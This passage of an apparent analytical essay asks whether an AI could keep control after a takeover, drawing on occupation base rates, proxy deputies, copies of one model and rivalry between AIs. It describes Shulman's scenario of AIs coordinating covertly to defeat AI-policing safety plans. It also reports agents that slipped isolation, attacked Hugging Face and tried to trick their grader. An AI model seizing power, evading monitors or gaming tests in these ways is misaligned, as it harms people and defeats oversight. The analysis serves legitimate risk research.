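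A lack of leverage seems to have mattered at least as much. American officials sometimes threatened to withhold money, once to get the Afghan government to enlarge the police and once, in 2020, to get it to release Taliban prisoners. Whether the government had done these things was much easier to check than whether a general was competent. The Americans also could not credibly threaten to abandon a bad army, because they needed it in order to leave. When Afghan units faltered, American troops often did the job for them, so the Afghans learned less.

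President Ashraf Ghani also had his own goals. He kept replacing commanders and often chose loyalists from particular ethnic groups, while well-trained officers' American ties became a liability. This weakened the army, but a president worried about a coup might still have preferred it.

Afghan soldiers had relied on the Americans to protect them from heavy losses and to make their own government pay them. They began to lose that support after the United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to leave. A former Afghan corps commander told SIGAR that the average soldier then went into "survival mode" and became open to other offers. The Taliban made such offers, and in May 2021, 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after private negotiations.

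The timing supports the Afghan officers who blame the American withdrawal. The same forces had fought for years, and taken heavy casualties, while they expected American support to continue. However, the officers have an obvious reason to blame the withdrawal, and the Defense Department disputed some of the inspector general's conclusions.

### Human deputies of an AI

An AI could solve part of this problem. It could count the soldiers at every base each morning and track every payment, so fictitious soldiers would probably not stay on the payroll for long. It would also have no voters at home who wanted it to leave, so it would avoid what the inspector general considered the main trigger of the Afghan collapse.

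A bigger problem could be that deputies would not trust the AI's promises. If it needs them only until it has enough robots, they will know that the arrangement is ending, as Afghan soldiers did after the United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its troops. A governor who expects to lose his post in three years has little reason to take risks for the AI now. He may hide weapons, protect his relatives from punishment or look for another patron. The AI could threaten him instead, but he would know that it could not easily carry out the threat while it still depended on him.

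Weak deputies also cause trouble. *Book Review Roundtable Understanding Proxy Warfare* cites Lake's point that a client who depends heavily on a patron is less able and less willing to make the local deals needed for political success. An AI might prefer deputies with no following of their own because they couldn't rebel. But these deputies would have little to offer the population and little influence over it, so the AI would have to do more of the governing itself.

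An AI's human deputies could still shirk, deceive and defect, though they would find it harder to do so unnoticed. They would also have less reason to defect if the AI had no organised enemy for them to join.

### Copies of one model

An AI with enough machines could avoid human deputies by giving their jobs to copies of itself. Copies start with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. If one copy has the goal of continuing AI rule, the others probably do too. Portugal's dictatorship fell because its officers no longer shared its goals, which might never happen with an army of copies.

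Shulman's takeover scenario relies on this kind of unity. He told Patel that some safety plans use one AI to police others, and that such plans fail if all the AIs want a takeover and act at the same moment. They might coordinate largely through implicit references in web pages or scientific papers that only an AI would recognise. Patel thought this was one of the more straightforward parts of the story. He compared the copies to worker ants, which readily die for a queen who carries their genes.

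The comparison works only if the copies pursue the same outcome, and identical weights do not guarantee that. Suppose training produces a model that aims to succeed at whatever task it is given. A copy in charge of mining and a copy in charge of defence would then have different goals, and could fight over the same robots much as ministries fight over a budget. Copies would also accumulate different memories, and some would need further training for specialised work. When an improved model was developed, the existing copies would have to decide whether to hand it power without being sure that it shared their goals.

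A ruler could limit this drift by wiping its copies' memories or restarting them from the original weights. It would then lose some of what the copies had learned, including about the people they were governing.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence about how copies cooperate comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and estimated that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies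 of a single research model.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated system that would grade them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grading worked. Within days the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided the work among teams and developed rules for who could stop a plan. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and recruiters pressured agents that had little left to lose.

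No human told the agents to form this group, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The incident is therefore good evidence that hundreds of copies of a current model can organise very quickly. Human resistance movements and occupiers usually need much longer.

The agents didn't always work together, though. One that had proposed a risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before handing in its work, because it decided the danger to its own task was too great. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object to a plan. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague, and some agents then began signing their messages. The version of the report on LessWrong quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

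The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI had not used one, and they could have passed with answers they already had. More than a thousand agents talked to one another without discovering this. A government of copies might make the same kind of error everywhere at once, and people who found a way to deceive one copy could try it on all of them.

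More than 90 percent of the agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. That figure is a poor guide to how many AI agents would join a conspiracy in general, because it leaves out the tens of thousands that never used the board. The agents that used it shared a problem and may have taken requests from others as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. The group also never had to divide anything scarce or survive a long setback. A large fraction of its members stopped running at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know, so its later behaviour is weak evidence of whether it would have held together.

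Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI systems to read most of the records, and they warn that these systems may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note.

### Experiments on AI teamwork

Controlled experiments have mostly found that AI agents work together less well than the Hugging Face incident suggests. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents separate features to add to the same program. The pairs succeeded about 30 percent less often, on average, than a single agent that handled both features. The paired agents sent vague or badly timed messages, misjudged each other's plans and broke commitments even when they had communicated well.

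Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the type of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Much of an occupation's work, such as watching separate towns or guarding separate power stations, would probably divide well, but moving scarce forces between those towns during a revolt would be harder to divide.

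Groups of agents can also settle on common rules without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, where agents met in pairs and earned rewards for choosing the same name for something. A small minority that kept using a different name could eventually convert the rest. If real AI governments worked like this, a few corrupted copies might do a lot of damage, but agreeing on a name is far simpler than agreeing on whom to obey.

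These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and most gave the agents short tasks, so they may understate what newer agents can do. The Hugging Face incident probably overstates what agents can do, because investigators study a conspiracy closely when it gets far enough to cause harm. Together, the experiments and the incident suggest that copies would agree to work together more easily than human officials do, but would still make many mistakes when they did.

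### How rivalry could help people

A world with several powerful AIs might not have a single ruler. If the AIs had different aims, each would have a reason to weaken the others, and people resisting one AI might get support from a rival, as the Afghans got foreign support against the Soviet Union.

An AI that still depended on human labour would have the most reason to seek human allies. It could offer a town medicine and protection if the residents ran a power station, and they could threaten to work for a rival AI instead. Deals would also be easier to enforce, since an AI that betrayed one town would find it harder to recruit others.

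Rivalry between AIs could also give people more time. Two AIs might each be able to destroy the other and hold back for that reason, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Each would have to keep much of its strength in reserve, leaving less for controlling people.

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, of north-eastern America show both the value of this position and how it can end. From 1701 they stayed formally neutral between the French and English empires for about half a century, and both courted them with gifts and trade. In 1763 France gave up its mainland colonies there, and Native nations across the region lost much of their bargaining power. Britain had already begun to cut back its gifts, and a major war against it broke out that year. The fighting led Britain to make some concessions, but the French did not return.

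Division among the AIs would help people less if the AIs all opposed them. Park and Tegmark's model of divide and conquer can show why. The table applies their formula to AIs that together are twice as strong as humanity.

| Parts the AIs are split into | Chance that people win if united | Chance that people win if split into 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 52% | 0.2% |
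| 10 | 80% | 0.1% |

Splitting the AIs helps a united humanity but, over this range, hurts a divided one. Even when the AIs are split into ten parts, each part is twice as strong as each human part, and people have to beat more of them to win. Divided humans would do better only if the AIs split into many more parts. The benefits of rivalry would have to come from AIs fighting one another or changing sides, which the model leaves out.

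### War between AIs

The opposing argument is that rival AIs would fight each other without giving people a say. During the Cold War, the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly and armed opposing sides in countries such as Angola and Afghanistan. Foreign weapons helped the Afghans drive out the Soviet army, but most of the dead were Afghans. An AI could likewise use human allies against a rival while treating them as expendable.

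Deterrence might also work less well between AIs than it did between the superpowers. Shulman told Patel that disunited AIs might avoid ruinous fights, and gave the example of two lions that hurt each other badly and so benefit the lions that stayed out. But an AI that could rebuild its industry without people would have less to fear from such a war. People also differ from the lions that stayed out, because they could not stay out of a war that involved nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

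Competition between AIs could make people worse off even without open war. An AI that thought it might fall behind would want to replace slow or unreliable workers sooner, and would be less willing to leave good land to people who produced nothing it needed.

Rival AIs might instead make peace on terms that harm people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. AIs might reach such bargains more easily than governments do if they could inspect each other's code or jointly build a successor to enforce the terms. The Hugging Face attack is slight evidence that different models can cooperate, since about 5 percent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest ran on another model. But both models came from OpenAI and had similar tasks, so the attack is weak evidence about AIs with different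 goals.

The case for welcoming rivalry among AIs is strongest while they still need human workers and each can prevent the others from winning quickly. Once they no longer need people, they have much less to gain from an alliance with humans, but their weapons still endanger people. Anyone who wanted to use the rivalry would therefore have to act early, when they would know least about which AI would keep its word. The Tlaxcalans sided with Cortés and supplied many of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs. Afterwards they kept their own local government and some privileges, but as subjects of Spain.

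## Which base rates to keep, adjust or discard

An AI that had just seized a country would belong to several reference classes with very different success rates. Occupiers succeeded 29 percent of the time by Edelstein's count. Great Powers fighting guerrillas won 81 percent of their wars before the First World War began and 40 percent afterward. The AI would presumably have helicopters, and states with helicopters won only 4 of 32 wars, or 13 percent, in Lyall and Wilson's data.

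Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability that gives real guidance, although people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. He suggests that probabilities are always relative to some description, so a ruler's probability of failing is undefined until someone specifies which facts about the ruler to take as given. He concedes that this doesn't settle which description to use in practice.

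The usual advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer, for example, can use the death rate of non-smoking women aged fifty. But no AI has taken over a country, so the narrowest class is empty, and every wider class contains rulers who differ from an AI in ways that might matter. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case, such as an AI takeover.

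### Carrying a rate to a new setting

A better rule is to apply a base rate to a new setting only to the extent that the causes behind it are also present there. The helicopter figure fails this test. States may send helicopters mainly to wars that are already going badly, and an AI would not face those difficulties just because it had helicopters.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the rule a mathematical form. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works at each age, and ask what it implies for New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, one can keep the result for each age group and change the mix:

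effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age).

Suppose the treatment cures 60 percent of younger people and 20 percent of older people. It will cure 40 percent of a city with equal numbers of each, but only 30 percent of a city where three-quarters are older.

Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Skills have no effect on the treatment, but they vary with age. If New Yorkers have different skills only because they learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result needs no correction. If they have different skills because they are older, it does need one. The skills data could look the same in both cases, so nobody can choose the right correction from the statistics alone. They conclude that whether a result carries over is "a causal, not statistical notion".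 If every mechanism might differ between the two places, no results carry over.

Applying a finding to a new setting seems circular, a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that the finding applies, we have to know how the causes work in the new setting, but if we knew that, we wouldn't need the finding. Steel proposes tracing the process step by step in the familiar setting, then comparing the two settings only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Toxicologists do something like this when rats and mice react differently to a poison and they have to decide which animal is the better guide to people. Nobody can study an AI occupier, but we can ask which steps led past occupiers to failure and whether an AI would have to go through them.

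Edelstein's cases allow a crude calculation like the New York one. Occupiers who shared an external enemy with the local population succeeded in six of seven cases (86 percent), while the others succeeded in one of seventeen (6 percent). His overall rate of 29 percent combines these two very different groups. An AI that had overthrown every government would share no external enemy with anyone, unless there were rival AIs, so the lower rate would be more relevant. That rate rests on a single success and on Edelstein's demanding definition of success, so it is too weak to use as a forecast. But it shows that some of the differences between an AI and past occupiers would count against the AI.

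### The findings case by case

The table applies the rule to the main findings about occupation and insurgency. Its columns are the five situations an AI might be in after a takeover. "Keep" means that most of the causes behind a finding would be present, so the finding is a fair starting point for estimating whether the AI could stay in control. "Adjust" means that only some would be present, and "up" and "down" refer to the ruler's chances. "Discard" means that the finding has almost no bearing.

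| Finding | A. Needs workers | B. Rules through people | C. Wants land and materials | D. Few people left | E. Gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most occupations fail (Edelstein) | Adjust up: a long stay is no failure | Adjust up: needs friendly governments, but can stay | Discard: wants no friendly state | Discard: nobody to occupy | Discard: no conquest |
| Modern states win about a third of wars against guerrillas (Lyall and Wilson) | Adjust up: rebels have no foreign backers | Keep: human soldiers do the fighting | Adjust up: only its sites matter | Discard: no population to hide in | Discard until people rebel |
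| Foreign occupiers do worse than other rulers (Lyall and Wilson) | Adjust: foreign to everyone, but can't go home | Adjust: local deputies soften it | Discard: governs nobody | Discard: governs nobody | Adjust: may come to seem foreign |
| Great Powers won 81% of wars against guerrillas before 1914 (Lyall and Wilson) | Adjust down: must hold every difficult place | Adjust down: collaborators may be scarcer | Keep: can choose its ground | Discard: no such wars | Discard until people rebel |
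| Imposed leaders often fall violently (Downes) | Adjust: matters if it uses human managers | Keep: its deputies are such leaders | Discard: no deputies | Discard: no deputies | Discard: leaders took office legally |
| Ruthless conquerors can exploit industrial economies (Liberman) | Adjust down: chips are easy to sabotage | Keep: Vichy France did this for Germany | Discard: needs no human output | Discard: no workforce | Discard: people work willingly |
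| Mechanised armies do worse (Lyall and Wilson) | Adjust: robots need no crews but may get few tips | Keep: human armies still use vehicles | Discard: needs few informers | Discard: no informers | Discard until people rebel |
| Moderate violence feeds rebellion (Zhukov) | Adjust: weaker if there is no rebel army to join | Keep: rebels can offer protection | Adjust: only near its sites | Discard: too few rebels | Adjust: matters if it represses protest |
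| New phone coverage cut violence in Iraq (Shapiro and Weidmann) | Adjust: can track phones, but may get few tips | Keep: people can call local forces | Adjust: needed only near its sites | Discard: few phones in use | Adjust: could stop revolts early |
| Insurgents' bombs stayed effective (Trebbi and colleagues) | Adjust up: learns faster, and rebels have no refuge | Adjust up: its allies learn faster too | Adjust up: learns faster, though its sites are fixed | Discard: few bomb makers | Discard until people rebel |

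More of the findings apply in Case B than in any other case, because humans would still be fighting and governing other humans. An AI's advice and weapons might improve its allies' chances, but their soldiers could still desert and their officials lie.

The pre-1914 win rate deserves more attention in case C than it usually gets. A self-sufficient AI that wanted only certain places would have nearly all the advantages MacDonald uses to explain that rate, including the freedom to choose where and when to fight. It would lack only local partners, and it would hardly need them. But the rulers counted in that rate were fighting people with no electronics and very little industry.

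The higher failure rate of foreign occupiers probably has at least two causes. People resist outsiders more readily, and outsiders can go home. An AI would have no home to go to, so part of that difference should disappear, but nobody has measured how large that part is.

The conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are missing from the table because three chosen successes don't make a rate.

Forecasters would most like to know how often resistance drove an occupier out. Edelstein doesn't report this, but his appendix supports a rough estimate. It lists popular opposition as the reason Britain left Iraq, and popular resistance among the failures in Istanbul, which makes 2 cases of 24. A broader count would add Egypt, Palestine, Cambodia and Lebanon, where armed resistance at least contributed to the occupier's departure. That makes 6 cases, or 25 percent, which is less than half the failure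 rate he gives. This estimate probably understates the danger to a ruler that meant to stay, because many of these occupiers left before people had much time to drive them out.

### Recalculating seven in twenty-six

People who distrust the record of occupations sometimes want to correct it by removing the failures that wouldn't apply to an AI. Edelstein's longer list shows what happens when they try. Edelstein covers 26 cases in his book, of which 7 were successes by one reviewer's count, or 27 percent. The other 19 include mixed results. Suppose that half of those 19 failed from causes an AI would lack, such as an impatient public at home. (Half of 19 is nine and a half, which is impossible as a count but harmless in an illustration.)

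Of the 26 occupations, 7 succeeded and 19 failed. If half of the failures happened for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI, the success rate can be adjusted in two ways. Counting those failures as successes gives 16.5 successes in 26 cases, or 63 percent. Dropping them leaves 7 successes in 16.5 cases, or 42 percent. If the share is four-fifths instead of half, the figures are 85 percent and 65 percent.

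Neither method is neutral. Let *q* be the chance that an occupier in one of the removed cases would have succeeded without the cause in question, and let *x* be the number of removed cases. The corrected rate is then

(7 + *qx*) / 26.

Counting the cases as successes sets *q* at 1, which assumes that all those occupiers would otherwise have won. Dropping the cases is equivalent to setting *q* to the success rate of the remaining cases, which assumes that the dropped occupations were otherwise no harder than the rest. If those occupations would all have failed for other reasons, *q* is 0 and the rate stays at 27 percent.

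Both methods also remove only failures. If an impatient public is a reason to drop a case, the successful American occupation of Japan should be dropped too, since Americans in 1945 were very eager to bring their soldiers home.

An AI might also lack the conditions that caused some occupations to succeed. In six of the seven successes in Edelstein's article, the occupier and the population shared an external enemy. The next table shows the results of applying each method to those six as well, either counting them as failures or dropping them. This assumes that the book has the same seven successes.

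| Share of the 19 that failed from causes an AI would lack | Failures counted as successes | Failures dropped | Failures and successes both recounted | Failures and successes both dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 63% | 42% | 40% | 10% |
| Four-fifths | 85% | 65% | 62% | 21% |

The same 26 occupations therefore support estimates from 10 to 85 percent, depending on assumptions nobody has established. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They also use Edelstein's definition of success, which an AI that never left could not meet.

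### Failures with several causes

An occupation that failed for several reasons might still have failed if one of them had been absent. Edelstein's appendix suggests this was common. He rates each case on his three conditions: a need for help, a shared external threat and a credible promise to leave. If a rating of "medium" counts as credible, nine of the thirteen failures lacked all three conditions and twelve lacked at least two. The exception is the occupation of Germany after the First World War, which failed even though people there wanted help and the occupiers' promise to leave was highly credible.

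As a simple model, suppose that three independent causes can each ruin an occupation, and that each is present 35 percent of the time. An occupation succeeds only if it escapes all three, which happens 0.65³, or about 27 percent, of the time. That matches the success rate in Edelstein's longer list. An occupier immune to one cause would succeed 42 percent of the time, and one immune to two would succeed 65 percent of the time.

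In this model, any given cause is present in about half of the failures. Counting all of those failures as successes would give a predicted success rate of 62 percent for an occupier immune to that cause. The correct rate is 42 percent, because many of those occupations would still have failed from another cause. Excluding every failure in which the cause was present gives the correct rate here, but only because the causes are independent and each one always makes an occupation fail.

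In practice, causes tend to occur together. If the three causes always occurred in the same occupations, an occupier immune to one of them would fail just as often. Nine failures lacked all three of Edelstein's conditions, which looks more like this pattern than like three independent dangers. Anyone who explains away the failures by citing a single cause, such as restraint, therefore has to show that the others wouldn't have been enough to produce them.

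### Seizing power and holding it

For an AI to rule permanently, it has to seize power and then keep it:

chance of lasting rule = chance of seizing power × chance of holding it once seized.

Rates from occupations bear only on the last term, the chance of holding power once it is seized. If the chance of seizing power were 20 percent and the chance of holding it were 42 percent, the chance of lasting rule would be about 8 percent. With an 85 percent chance of holding power, it would be 17 percent. Shulman's figure of one in four or one in five for a forcible takeover can't simply be used as the first term, because he thinks an AI that seized power would keep it, so for him the chance of seizing power is nearly the same as the chance of lasting rule.

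The chance that an AI takes over and the chance that it then keeps control are also connected. An AI that had beaten every army in the world would probably be far more capable than an AI picked at random, and so better able to keep control. Past occupiers had usually won a war too, but often against one much weaker country, which is much weaker evidence of capability. But an AI that expected to lose control afterwards might decide not to attack, so the difficulty of holding power could also make a takeover less likely.

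An unsuccessful occupation can also do enormous harm. The Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan after around one million Afghans had died. Even if an AI has only a small chance of ruling permanently, people may not have a good chance of coming through its rule safely.

### What remains after discarding a rate

Deciding that the failures of human occupiers are irrelevant removes a reason for optimism, but it isn't evidence that an AI would succeed. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that an AI would keep power, then lowers the chance to one in four after reading about Vietnam and Afghanistan. If the forecaster later becomes convinced that those occupiers failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI, the estimate should return to even odds, and raising it to nine in ten would take other evidence.

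Under Bayes's rule, we should multiply the odds that the AI could hold power by the ratio of how probable the evidence would be if it could to how probable the evidence would be if it couldn't. If the American defeats came entirely from causes that have nothing to do with AI, they would be equally probable either way, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds wouldn't change.

Other evidence includes surveillance in Xinjiang and the possible speed of automated industry, which favour the AI, and current AI's dependence on human labour, which favours people. Each has to pass the same test as the occupations. For example, Xinjiang's record applies only to an AI that could find substitutes for China's many police and informers.

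If the takeover is gradual, most of the base rates in the table don't apply, and governments that already hold office may be a more useful reference class. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. If this carries over, an established AI ruler would have more to fear from a split among its copies or its human partners than from the public. But copies of one AI might lack the usual motive of human insiders, which is to take the ruler's job themselves.

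### Choosing causes to suit a conclusion

One objection to the transfer rule is that analysts can pick whichever causes of failure let them discard the cases they dislike. People who fear AI can attribute failed occupations to the occupiers' restraint, while people who don't can attribute them to nationalism. Edelstein's 24 cases are too few to settle the argument statistically, because three causes that are each either present or absent can combine in eight ways, which leaves an average of three cases per combination.

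The objection is right that the rule leaves room for bias, but the historical record limits which causes are believable. Restraint can't fully explain why occupations fail, because the Soviet Union showed hardly any in Afghanistan and still lost. The option to leave can't fully explain it either, because Rhodesia's government didn't have that option and also lost. Nationalism doesn't always make an occupation fail, as the occupations of Denmark and France show.

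Analysts can also choose which causes justify discarding a case before they see which cases this will remove, and then look for the same causes among the successes. They should be suspicious of a cause that appears only in failures they would like to discard.

Pearl and Bareinboim point out that researchers prefer listing "threats" (ways a finding might fail to carry over) to stating the assumptions under which it would carry over, which makes such arguments hard to resolve. Listing threats makes researchers look careful, while a clear assumption invites criticism. In the debate about AI, it is similarly safe to say that an AI would be unlike the American army. It is riskier to say that the Americans would have won in Vietnam with fewer scruples, because historians can check that claim against the tonnage of bombs dropped. But only the riskier kind of claim could justify reclassifying a failure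 as a success.

People who state their assumptions can identify where they disagree. Two forecasters might agree that half of the failures involved impatient publics and disagree only about *q*, the chance that those occupiers would otherwise have won. Evidence about those particular occupations can change their minds.

### How forecasters have used base rates

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with two groups who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The eleven sceptics included nine "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other questions. The eleven concerned participants were experts in the field, referred by the study's funder and the effective altruism community. The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The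 median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

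The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed partly because they started from different reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction look very unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

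Both starting points have to pass the transfer rule. The world has changed slowly partly because people need years to learn skills, build factories and persuade one another, and AI might shorten some of these delays much more than others. The large mammals died out because humans hunted them and changed their habitats. Unlike people, the animals could not bargain, organise or understand what was happening. Humans also did not depend on the animals' labour, so the comparison is much closer to an AI that wants only land than to one that depends on human workers.

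The sceptics' low figure is also weak evidence about whether an AI could hold power. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than one million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Permanent AI rule over billions of people would not meet that definition. Ryan Greenblatt made a related complaint in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), a summary of the study. He found the focus on extinction confusing and thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI.

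The groups were closer on some broader questions. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median chance of a severe outcome over the next thousand years was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned group. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median year of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

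The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would. In one question, participants forecast whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, but would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25 to about 23 percent if it didn't.

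The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The forecasts date from 2023, three years before hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted than any argument about mammoths, but the question they answered also requires a finding that AI models can avoid being shut down.
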